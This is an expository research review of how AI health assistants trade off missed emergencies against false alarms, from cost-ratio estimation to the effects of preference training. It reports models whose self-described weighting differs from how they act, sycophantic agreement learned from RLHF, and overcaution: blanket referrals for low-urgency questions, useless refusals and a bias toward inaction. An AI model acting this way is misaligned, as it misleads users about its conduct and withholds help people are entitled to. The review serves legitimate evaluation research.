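The evidence for over-warning is strongest at the lower threshold, where the assistant decides whether someone needs a doctor at all. ChatGPT Health and most of the models in CARE-Bench recommended professional care too readily, especially when they had little information. Gemini Pro was a clear exception. A false alarm at this threshold usually leads to an appointment rather than a night in an emergency department.

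Present assistants don't all err in the same direction when judging whether a case is an emergency. ChatGPT Health leaned toward under-warning in January 2026, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on breathing problems in July, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini leaned toward over-warning. The direction also varies by subject. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, ChatGPT over-triaged 15% of cancer patients' calls and under-triaged 5%, and all three assistants tested recognised every case in the most urgent category. Perhaps a known cancer diagnosis makes a model more cautious, but the test had too few cases to tell.

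The evidence on older tools is also inconclusive. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates of 2 to 17% and over-triage rates of 8 to 29%. No study in the review attributed a serious injury to the tools, but rare harms are easy to miss. The studies also defined errors differently, and the one with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm.

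The mix of cases in a test can also inflate a model's score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the cases were emergencies, so an assistant that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%. A test of scam warnings that contained only scams would inflate scores even more, because an assistant that distrusted every message would get full marks. The test would also need genuine messages from banks, including odd-looking ones, to measure both missed scams and false alarms.

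All the results above concern health, so they can't replace such a test. An assistant that readily recommends a doctor may still be slow to question a clause in a lease, where its training examples are different and it has no familiar advice such as "see your doctor" to give.

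## What cost ratio do models act on, and does it hold steady?

An assistant may miss an emergency because it estimated the danger as unlikely, or because it recognised the danger but required more certainty before sending anyone to hospital. Error rates don't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can tell them apart by working out the cost ratio that a model's choices imply. Recent models mostly behave as though a miss is worse than a false alarm, though how much worse depends on the model, its settings and sometimes the wording of the question.

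### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

The researcher describes a patient and asks the model for the probability that the patient needs emergency care. In a separate conversation, the researcher repeats the description and asks only whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Keeping the conversations separate stops the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other.

A model may send a patient to hospital because it rates an emergency as likely, or because it rates one as unlikely but treats a miss as very harmful. The decision alone doesn't show which, but comparing the model's decisions with its stated probabilities over hundreds of cases shows the probability at which it starts sending people to hospital. If that is one in six, the model behaves as though a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm.

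Models don't switch cleanly at one probability, so researchers fit a curve called a logit model, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. With p as the stated probability, and c_FN and c_FP as the costs of a miss and a false alarm, it is:

log-odds of warning = [p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP] / s

The bracket is the expected cost of silence minus the expected cost of warning, and s measures how erratic the choices are. At the warning threshold the bracket is zero, so the model warns half the time.

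Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 5% chance of an emergency and sends 20 of them to hospital. It gives another 100 a 30% chance and sends 83. The log-odds of warning are ln(20/80), or −1.39, for the first group and ln(83/17), or 1.59, for the second. Setting s to 1 gives two equations:

0.05 × c_FN − 0.95 × c_FP = −1.39

0.30 × c_FN − 0.70 × c_FP = 1.59

The solution is a cost of about 10 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, a ratio of 5:1. Only the ratio is meaningful, because doubling s along with both costs would predict the same choices. Real studies use far more cases and estimate the costs that make the observed choices most likely.

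*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) used the same kind of curve outside medicine, to find the price at which models would accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf. For a pain halfway to the limit of tolerance, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5, while GPT-4o began at almost €150. Mixtral refused the pain at any price, although it would accept any reward for waiting an extra hour for a food delivery. Evidently, models' default weightings can differ greatly on a question that nobody trained them to answer in a particular way.

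### Default weightings in emergency triage

In July 2026, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues applied the method to the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning. All 18 configurations ranked the clear emergencies well above the other cases. In a harder version, emergencies also included patients whom doctors might have sent either to hospital or to a doctor within two days, and the areas under the ROC curve fell to between 0.86 and 0.94.

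When the prompt mentioned no costs, the configurations ranged from moderately to strongly favouring safety. This default varied with both the model and its reasoning level. A company that lowered an assistant's reasoning level to save money could therefore unintentionally change how readily the assistant warns people.

A single ratio described each configuration fairly well. A rule that sent patients to hospital whenever the model's stated probability exceeded the recovered threshold generally matched 80 to 100% of the model's decisions. The models' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though nobody had told them how to weigh the two errors.

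These ratios come from a yes-or-no question about the emergency department. A model's default may differ in ordinary conversation, where it can also suggest seeing a doctor the next day.

### Stating a ratio in the prompt

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues then told the models how to weigh the errors, using ratios from 1:100, where a needless referral is a hundred times as bad as a miss, to 100:1. They inferred a ratio from the models' new decisions and compared it with the one they had specified.

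GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering closely followed the requested cost ratio over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models favoured safety almost regardless of the requested ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the requested ratio was extreme.

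When a model adjusts too little to the ratio it is given, this matters most to people who asked for great caution. Suppose a clinic asks for 100:1 and the model acts on 20:1. The model then raises the alarm only when the risk is above about 5%, instead of 1%, so it tells a patient with a 3% risk to stay at home even though the clinic wanted her seen.

Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can apply the wrong threshold if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose it states 40% when the true risk is 10%. A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm wants to see everyone whose true risk is above 10%, so it should set the threshold at a stated 40% by giving the model a ratio of only 1.5:1. If it gives the model 9:1 instead, the model will refer everyone above a stated 10%, including many people whose true risk is much lower. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues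 suggest choosing the threshold from a modest sample of cases that local doctors have reviewed, which corrects for the poor calibration as long as the model still ranks patients correctly by risk.

The prompts in this experiment were also unusually explicit, with a numerical cost for each error and an instruction to minimise the expected total. A worried parent is more likely to write "I'd rather be safe than sorry", and the experiment doesn't show how far that wording would move the threshold.

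Small models often make the wrong decision even when given the costs of each error. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues drew decisions from 20 datasets covering finance, education, equipment failure and other subjects. In one, needless support for a struggling student costs 100 and failing to help one who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. The small models often made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given, though targeted training reduced this.

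### Was ChatGPT Health applying the wrong weighting?

ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the clear emergencies and, according to Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. In their interpretation, it in effect prioritised avoiding needless referrals. On the same cases, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94 to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%. Because all the models ranked patients well by urgency, the researchers attribute much of the difference to how the models weighed missed emergencies against false alarms.

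They support this with an experiment on GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the product. Telling the model that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 50%, without adding needless referrals.

The researchers caution that a high threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, because the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent weighting. They also could not reproduce the product, because the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the product's instructions, safeguards or settings. But the product's published decisions agreed best with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, so the researchers probably had the right model.

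The first caveat looks serious, because a different weighting of missed emergencies and false alarms would not alone have made ChatGPT Health a good triage tool. Its odds of sending a patient to hospital were only about eight times as high for emergencies as for other cases. For the three comparison models, they were at least 40 times as high, even assuming that one model had both the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate. If ChatGPT Health's odds ratio stayed the same at a lower threshold, it would have to send about 65% of the other patients to hospital to catch 94% of emergencies.

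GPT-5-mini's default is another reason for doubt. Like the other models, it favoured safety when Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked their yes-or-no question without stating costs. The product built on it tended the opposite way, so the product's configuration or the original test's four-level answer scale probably contributed. All these figures also come from only four emergency vignettes.

### What models report about their own weighting

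*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer reliably when asked how they weigh the two errors. The researchers gave models four diagnostic tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, so the researchers inferred a cost for deferring as well as for each kind of error.

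Each model also gave relative costs for the three outcomes, first in general and then for particular patients. The table shows how often each model's actual decision was the best one according to each set of costs.

| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for the patient | Costs recovered from its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
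| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

With three options, a random guess would match a third of decisions, so the reports from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than guessing would. All the models tended to report a higher cost ratio of misses to false alarms than they acted on, so a user who relied on these reports would expect more caution than the models showed.

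The comparison slightly favours the recovered costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. The question about costs was also ambiguous, because it asked what the costs *should* be when designing a system to support doctors, and a model could answer that sensibly and still act differently. The results show that a model's stated policy is a poor guide to its behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it can't describe its behaviour when asked directly.

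In some tasks, models deferred almost every time, as if deferring cost nearly nothing. A model that always defers fits its recovered costs perfectly, so a high figure in the last column doesn't always mean the model weighed the costs carefully. Models may also have taken the deferral question, which was whether they *could* decide, as a question about their confidence.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem when they let several leading models decline to answer questions and varied the penalty for a mistake. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was so extreme that they would have scored best by declining often. Whether a model holds back too much or too little seems to depend on the task and on how the researcher presents the option to decline.

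Telling models the costs had mixed effects on the diagnostic tasks. The cost ratios inferred from their decisions usually moved toward the ones Yamin, Tang and colleagues had requested, but a minority moved away. This happened more often for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm than for the cost of deferring. DeepSeek-R1 moved in the wrong direction most often, Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, and GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often. The better results in July may reflect newer models or the simpler choice between two options.

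Giving models a probability also changed how they weighed the costs. When the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate, models deferred less, and the cost of deferring inferred from their choices rose. GPT-5 with high reasoning then acted consistently with a single set of costs in 100% of cases, up from 75%. The prompt presented the number as an existing estimate but didn't say where it came from, so a model could reasonably have treated it as new evidence. Still, a developer who adds a risk calculator to an assistant should check whether it changes the assistant's threshold as well as its estimates.

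### Cost information inside the model

A model might ignore a stated cost ratio because it doesn't register the costs, or because it registers them but doesn't use them properly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for information about the costs inside four older models whose internal workings can be inspected. The models read descriptions of 768 women and, without reasoning first, classified each woman's diabetes risk in one word, HIGH or LOW.

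The researchers used probes, which are simple statistical rules for reading information from a network's internal activity. In all four models, probes recovered the patient's risk about as well as standard prediction methods estimated it from the same data. They also identified whether the prompt had made misses or false alarms more costly. Early in processing, the probes may have been detecting only the different wording of the two prompts, but the information was still present when the model was forming its answer.

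The models seldom used the cost ratio correctly. A model should move toward HIGH when the cost of a miss rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and toward LOW when the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a miss. Liu and colleagues tested each model with three wordings of the costs. A model passed with a given wording if it moved the right way for most patients in both tests. Only two of the 12 model-wording pairs passed. The table shows both, along with three of the failures.

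| Model | Wording | Right way when misses cost more | Right way when false alarms cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 99.9% of patients | 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | "X-fold more serious" | 0.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | "X-fold more serious" | 7.6% | 96.5% |

Whichever error became more serious, Llama 3.1 8B moved toward HIGH and the smaller Qwen model toward LOW. Both seem to have responded to the larger number without connecting it to the right error. The larger Qwen model did well with the original wording, but when the prompt called a missed diagnosis "X-fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert, raising X made it less likely to warn nearly everyone.

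The count of two in 12 depends partly on the ratios compared. When the cost ratio rose only from 2:1 to 10:1, Llama 3.1 70B's answers shifted in the right direction for most patients in all three wordings. But Liu and colleagues checked only the direction and order of the changes, not whether they were large enough. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 lowers the odds of disease needed to justify a warning by a factor of ten, while Llama's odds of answering HIGH only about doubled. Llama's odds need not change by the same factor as the threshold, but its response looks weak.

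These models date from 2024, and the researchers did not let them reason, so the results are weak evidence about the best current assistants. They are more relevant to cheap tools that run on a clinic's own computers, where a developer might write "a miss is 20 times worse" in the prompt and assume the instruction works.

### Four tests of a coherent weighting

If an assistant really applies a cost ratio, its behaviour should pass four tests:

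- **Direction:** it warns more readily when misses become more costly, and less readily when false alarms do.
- **Size:** its threshold moves as far as the new ratio requires.
- **Rewording:** its threshold stays the same when the wording changes but the costs don't.
- **Self-report:** the ratio it describes is the one it acts on.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most thorough test of rewording. It put the same decision to models in three ways. One version told the model to act if the probability was at least 10%, another said a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that would win nine points or lose one. All three imply a 10% threshold. The decisions concerned screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social-science experiments.

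GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the intended threshold in all three versions. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and these models often accepted bets only at a higher probability. The higher threshold is not necessarily irrational, since people who dislike risk might do the same, but a threshold that changes with wording would be a problem in an assistant whose users describe their priorities in different ways.

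The table combines the results of the four studies. "Doubtful" marks the models whose weighting changed when the prompt included their own estimate.

| Study and system | Direction | Size | Rewording | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder: GPT-5.6 Terra | Pass | Close | Pass | Not tested |
| Yamin, Kelly and colleagues: GPT-5.4; GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 with reasoning | Pass | Close over most of the range | Mostly pass | Not tested |
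| Same study: Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Pass | Too weak | Mostly pass | Not tested |
| Same study: GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 without reasoning | Hardly move | Fail | Unresponsive in both versions | Not tested |
| Yamin, Tang and colleagues: GPT-5, high reasoning | Usually pass | Sometimes | Doubtful | Fail |
| Same study: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout | Usually pass | Often miss | Doubtful | Fail |
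| Liu and colleagues: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B | Pass in one wording of three | Not tested | Fail | Not tested |
| Same study: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fail | Not tested | Fail | Not tested |

No system has passed all four tests, but the newest ones have not been given the self-report test. The rewording test in the July study was also fairly easy, since it only replaced the costs with the equivalent threshold. Among the models tested, more capable ones and those that reason before answering generally do better, so an assistant's inability to follow a stated ratio may be temporary. But a model can follow instructions perfectly and still have a poor default threshold when it gets none.

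### Are the stated probabilities beliefs?

A recovered ratio is accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate it match the ones that guide the model's decisions. Suppose a model states a probability twice as high as the one it acts on. A threshold that appears to be one in six is then actually one in 12, and the ratio is 11:1 instead of 5:1. If the stated probability is unrelated to the decision, the recovered ratio is meaningless.

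Random error in the probabilities a model states has little effect on the cost ratio recovered from them. When Yamin, Tang and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical recovered ratio changed by at most 2.5%. But this doesn't show what happens if a model exaggerates every probability in the same way.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests, without assuming anything about costs, whether a model's stated probability contains everything it knows about whether a patient is ill. If it does, the model's decision should not help predict illness once the probability is known. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one group. If heart disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities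 left out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but the stronger models' stated probabilities omitted little information. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Passing would not have proved that the stated probabilities were the models' beliefs, since a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

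Models may also have more than one measure of confidence, so a single stated number may leave out part of what guides a decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that four models expressed in words with a separate, calibrated measure. The two were only loosely correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each helped predict when the model would decline to answer.

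The strongest evidence for using stated probabilities comes from Smolin and Wilder. They asked each model 16 questions about every case and looked for one underlying degree of belief that would predict all the answers. In the best models, the answer to a single question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all 16. The objection is therefore much less convincing for these models than for weak ones.

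The same study shows why asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations can still mislead. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. A model may therefore state 5% in one conversation, then reason its way to 15% in the other before deciding. The researcher would conclude that the model weighs the two errors erratically, when its probability estimate had changed.

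The doubt about beliefs affects how researchers explain an assistant's errors more than how they count them. They can compare its advice with doctors' judgments and measure its misses and false alarms without knowing what it believes. They need its stated probabilities to decide whether changing the threshold would help. A user who sees both a probability and a recommendation also has a practical reason to want them to agree. If an assistant tells the woman with the sore calf that a clot is 5% likely and sends her to hospital, but tells another user with the same priorities and a 10% risk to stay at home, at least one of them has had bad advice, whatever the assistant believes.

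## What preference training teaches about the two errors

Most recent models act as though a miss is worse than a false alarm, although their developers don't appear to have told them how many times worse. Much of a model's behaviour comes from preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better, but not by how much. Preference training can therefore teach an assistant to reassure people whenever a danger is unlikely, even if the occasional miss is a disaster. Other influences push toward caution, and whether the assistant warns or reassures depends on the subject and on what the user already believes.

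### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict text. In the usual form of preference training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, its developers then have it write two answers to the same message and ask a judge to pick the better one. They use many thousands of these choices to fit a separate reward model that scores any answer. They then adjust the assistant to write high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model but makes the same assumption about how judges choose.

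That assumption is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then:

probability that a judge prefers a = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The probability that a response is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Developers see only the choices, so they look for the scores that make those choices most likely.

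In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how the scores change the assistant's answers in an idealised case. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push toward high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If reassuring answers all score d points more than warnings, the odds that the assistant reassures rather than warns rise by a factor of e^(βd).

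### How a hundredfold loss disappears

Suppose many users describe the same vague leg pain. For 90% of them it is harmless, and reassurance is slightly better than a warning because it saves a trip, so its value is 1 against 0. The other 10% have a clot, and for them reassurance is a disaster, with a value of −100 against 0 for a warning. On average:

expected value of reassurance = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

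expected value of a warning = 0

A miss here does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the assistant should warn users whose risk is above 1/101, or about 1%. These users have a 10% risk, so it should warn all of them.

Now suppose the judges can see how each case ended. They prefer reassurance nine times in ten, and the formula converts this into a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of reassurance. An assistant that reassured half of these users before training will reassure 90% of them after training with β at 1, and 99% with β at 2. The gap would be the same if the disaster were valued at −1,000,000, because a judge who prefers the warning still records only one preference.

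Reassurance would win whenever the danger was less likely than not. That rule is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, so the comparisons in effect give both errors the same weight, even though a miss is 100 times as bad.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing fact a hidden context, meaning that it affects the judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. With only two answers, this is a majority vote. A third answer shows how far the ranking can go wrong. Suppose the assistant can also advise rest and list the signs that should send the user to hospital, and that this answer is worth 0.9 if the pain is harmless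 and −10 if it is a clot.

| Answer | Value if harmless (90%) | Value if a clot (10%) | Expected value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 1 | −100 | −9.1 | 90% |
| Advise rest and list the signs | 0.9 | −10 | −0.19 | 50% |
| Send to hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The ranking by comparisons won is the exact reverse of the ranking by expected value.

The hidden context can also be who is judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off customers prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most students a few seconds but may keep poorer ones out of college. A warning that matters only to people with a rare condition could disappear in the same way. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of expected values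 from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Comparisons can also fail to show that a loss on one question is larger than a loss on another. This matters because a change in training that improves the answer to one question can worsen the answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 test comparisons through a training run, and on 27% of them the model fit the judges' preferences worse at the end than at the start. If judges record one win for correcting a dangerous medical error and one for better style, developers can't tell from the data which improvement to sacrifice, and two small gains in style can outweigh the medical correction.

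### When comparisons keep the size

In the leg-pain example, the problem arises because the judges know how each case ended. A doctor who sees only what the user wrote can weigh a 10% chance of disaster against saving the user a trip, and prefer the warning every time. Training on her choices would rightly favour the warning. Giving judges more information than the assistant has can therefore make their comparisons a worse guide. But the doctor has to weigh small risks well. If she settles on "probably a strain" without considering the danger, her choices will again favour reassurance.

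The problem also shrinks if the conversation contains the deciding fact. Once a user has said that one calf is much larger than the other, the reward model can learn to score reassurance differently for her than for users whose calves are the same size.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another case in which comparisons still give the right order. Hidden circumstances can change the value of every answer, as long as the changes are random amounts drawn independently from the same distribution and that distribution isn't too unusual. Differences in taste between judges might come close to meeting these conditions, but the leg-pain example doesn't, because the value of reassurance varies by 101 points while the value of a warning stays at zero.

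People make fewer mistakes when the difference between two answers is large, so judges' mistakes can carry information about the size of that difference. If each judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the example as scores, judges choose reassurance 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and almost never when it is worse by 100. Reassurance still wins 66% of comparisons overall, so training favours it. If the judges are much less decisive, so that a difference of 100 affects them only as much as a difference of 1 did before, reassurance wins about 48%. Training would then favour the warning, but only with judges so indecisive that they choose reassurance in 27% of the cases where it is disastrous.

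Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse this kind of noisy choice among users who want different things in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If developers could show one person the same pair of answers many times, they could work out how strongly she preferred one from how often she chose it. They can't work this out from single choices by many different people. The possible loss grows as choices become more decisive. If users prefer an ideal answer to a worthless one more than 99% of the time, then in the worst case, any method that gets one comparison from each user delivers only about 39% of the possible average benefit.

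Developers could instead ask labellers how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on choices.

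Nobody actually paid, and the conversations were mostly ordinary chatbot exchanges. In one example with a high price, the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error code. The results therefore don't show that people can price a rare danger sensibly. Labellers who knew how each case had ended would still have to price enough dangerous cases for the average to be right.

### A robot that became too cautious

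In the leg-pain example, Bradley–Terry training makes an assistant too reassuring. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case of the opposite in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They simulated a robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch. A small language model read a description of each push and gave probabilities for 12 outcomes, nine of which were hazards, such as hitting the object or dropping the cube. Its probabilities were accurate at first. In new layouts, its estimates of the total risk of a hazard were off by about 2.4 percentage points on average.

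The researchers then trained the model further on pairs of outcomes. A truthful judge picked the outcome closer to what had happened, and training raised that outcome's probability relative to the other's. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulated versions of the push.

An outcome can win such a comparison without ever happening. If the cube reaches its target cleanly every time, "stops elsewhere on the table" still beats "hits the object and falls off" because it is closer to what happened, and so it gains probability. More comparisons don't correct this, because the formula fits how often an outcome wins rather than how often it occurs. An alternative method that used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule kept the probabilities accurate.

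The robot was supposed to go ahead if the probability of a hazard was at most 23%, a threshold chosen for the original model. After the extra training, it needlessly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, and wrongly approved none, down from 3.7%. When the researchers counted a hazard as nine times as bad as a success was good, this extra caution happened to protect against hazards, and the model did better than the one trained by the alternative method. Choosing a new threshold removed nearly all of the harm from the false alarms, but it required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

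The experiment used one small model, one simulated task and one judge. The direction of the error also depended on the list of outcomes. Nearly half of the misplaced probability fell on four physically impossible outcomes, all of them hazards, and without these the average loss from bad decisions fell below one percentage point. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the same training can make a model underestimate danger. The judges used to train assistants usually compare whole answers, not possible outcomes. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that preference training makes assistants alarmist, but it shows that a warning threshold chosen before further training may be wrong afterwards.

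### Agreement and confidence

One of the best-documented biases of real judges is a preference for answers that agree with the user, which trains models to be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

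The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but the questions were not about personal dangers. The mechanism is still worrying for uncertain cases. According to Shapira and colleagues' formula, training changes a model's behaviour most when it could easily have answered either way, and hardly at all when it was already sure. Training would therefore change a model's answer about a sore calf much more than its answer about an obvious heart attack.

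Sycophancy can lead to either error, depending on what the user already believes. An assistant that goes along with "it's probably just a strain" could miss a danger, and one that goes along with "I'm sure it's a clot" could raise a false alarm and frighten an anxious user further. The WhatsApp health chatbots that withdrew their advice when patients made light of their symptoms were deferring to users in the first way, although nobody has traced their behaviour to preference training.

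Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the scores of agreeing answers just enough to stop training from making agreement more common. They have calculated this penalty but not tested it. The penalty applies only when the user is mistaken, so developers would need training examples in which they know whether the danger is real.

People's dislike of hedging pushes an assistant more clearly toward reassurance when dangers are rare. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people whose choices train language models tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. If they prefer "this is a strain" to "this is probably a strain, but it could be a clot", the assistant learns to state the likelier explanation and leave out the danger.

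Medical disclaimers also declined significantly between 2022 and 2025 and are now rare, at least in answers about medical images, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. The research behind that report, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), covers both models that interpret images and models that answer questions in text. The decline fits a dislike of hedging, but developers may also have removed disclaimers on purpose. A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" also differs from a warning, because it describes the assistant rather than the user's condition.

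### Referrals and refusals

Models still very often advise patients to see a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real questions from patients in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient in some form to consult a professional. Two raters had judged a third of the questions to be of low urgency, suitable for self-care or a later check. At least 91% of the answers to these questions included the advice, since only 27 of all the answers lacked it.

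The models varied the strength of their advice, giving more urgent referrals for urgent questions. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4o told patients plainly to see a professional, or to do so urgently, in 88 to 89% of answers, compared with 74% for DeepSeek-V3. A language model did most of the rating, and its ratings agreed only moderately with doctors' ratings on some of the answers.

The format of a question also affects how often models add a warning. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ten models included a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. Some models that nearly always gave a disclaimer in text never gave one for an image. A user may therefore get a less cautious answer when she uploads a scan than when she describes her pain, even though a mistake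 would be just as harmful.

Training against harmful answers is a likely source of excess caution. In a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, judges chose the more helpful answer in half the cases and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on ordinary questions and on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

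| Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher, trick prompts | More helpful answer scored higher, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons identified the more helpful answer no more often than chance. Training an assistant on its scores would do little to discourage useless refusals. When developers combine helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the number of each affects the balance between the two goals, regardless of how much harm a missed danger or a false alarm does.

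To reduce this problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a range of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range. One version of the method cut the share of harmful answers that scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making the model worse at recognising helpful answers. Applied to the leg pain, the method could detect that reassurance is sometimes the worse answer, but whether the loss was −2 or −100 couldn't be determined from choices alone.

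A refusal may look cautious and still count as a missed danger. When someone asks whether she can take two medicines together and the assistant says only that it can't give medical advice, she gets no warning if the combination is dangerous.

### A bias toward doing nothing

Chat training may also make models favour inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models were more likely than people were to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that reversing the wording of everyday dilemmas revealed a gap between "yes" and "no" of 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in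 the models and 4.6 in people.

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find what caused the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chat training caused the biases in Llama 3.1, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible or whether the same is true of other models.

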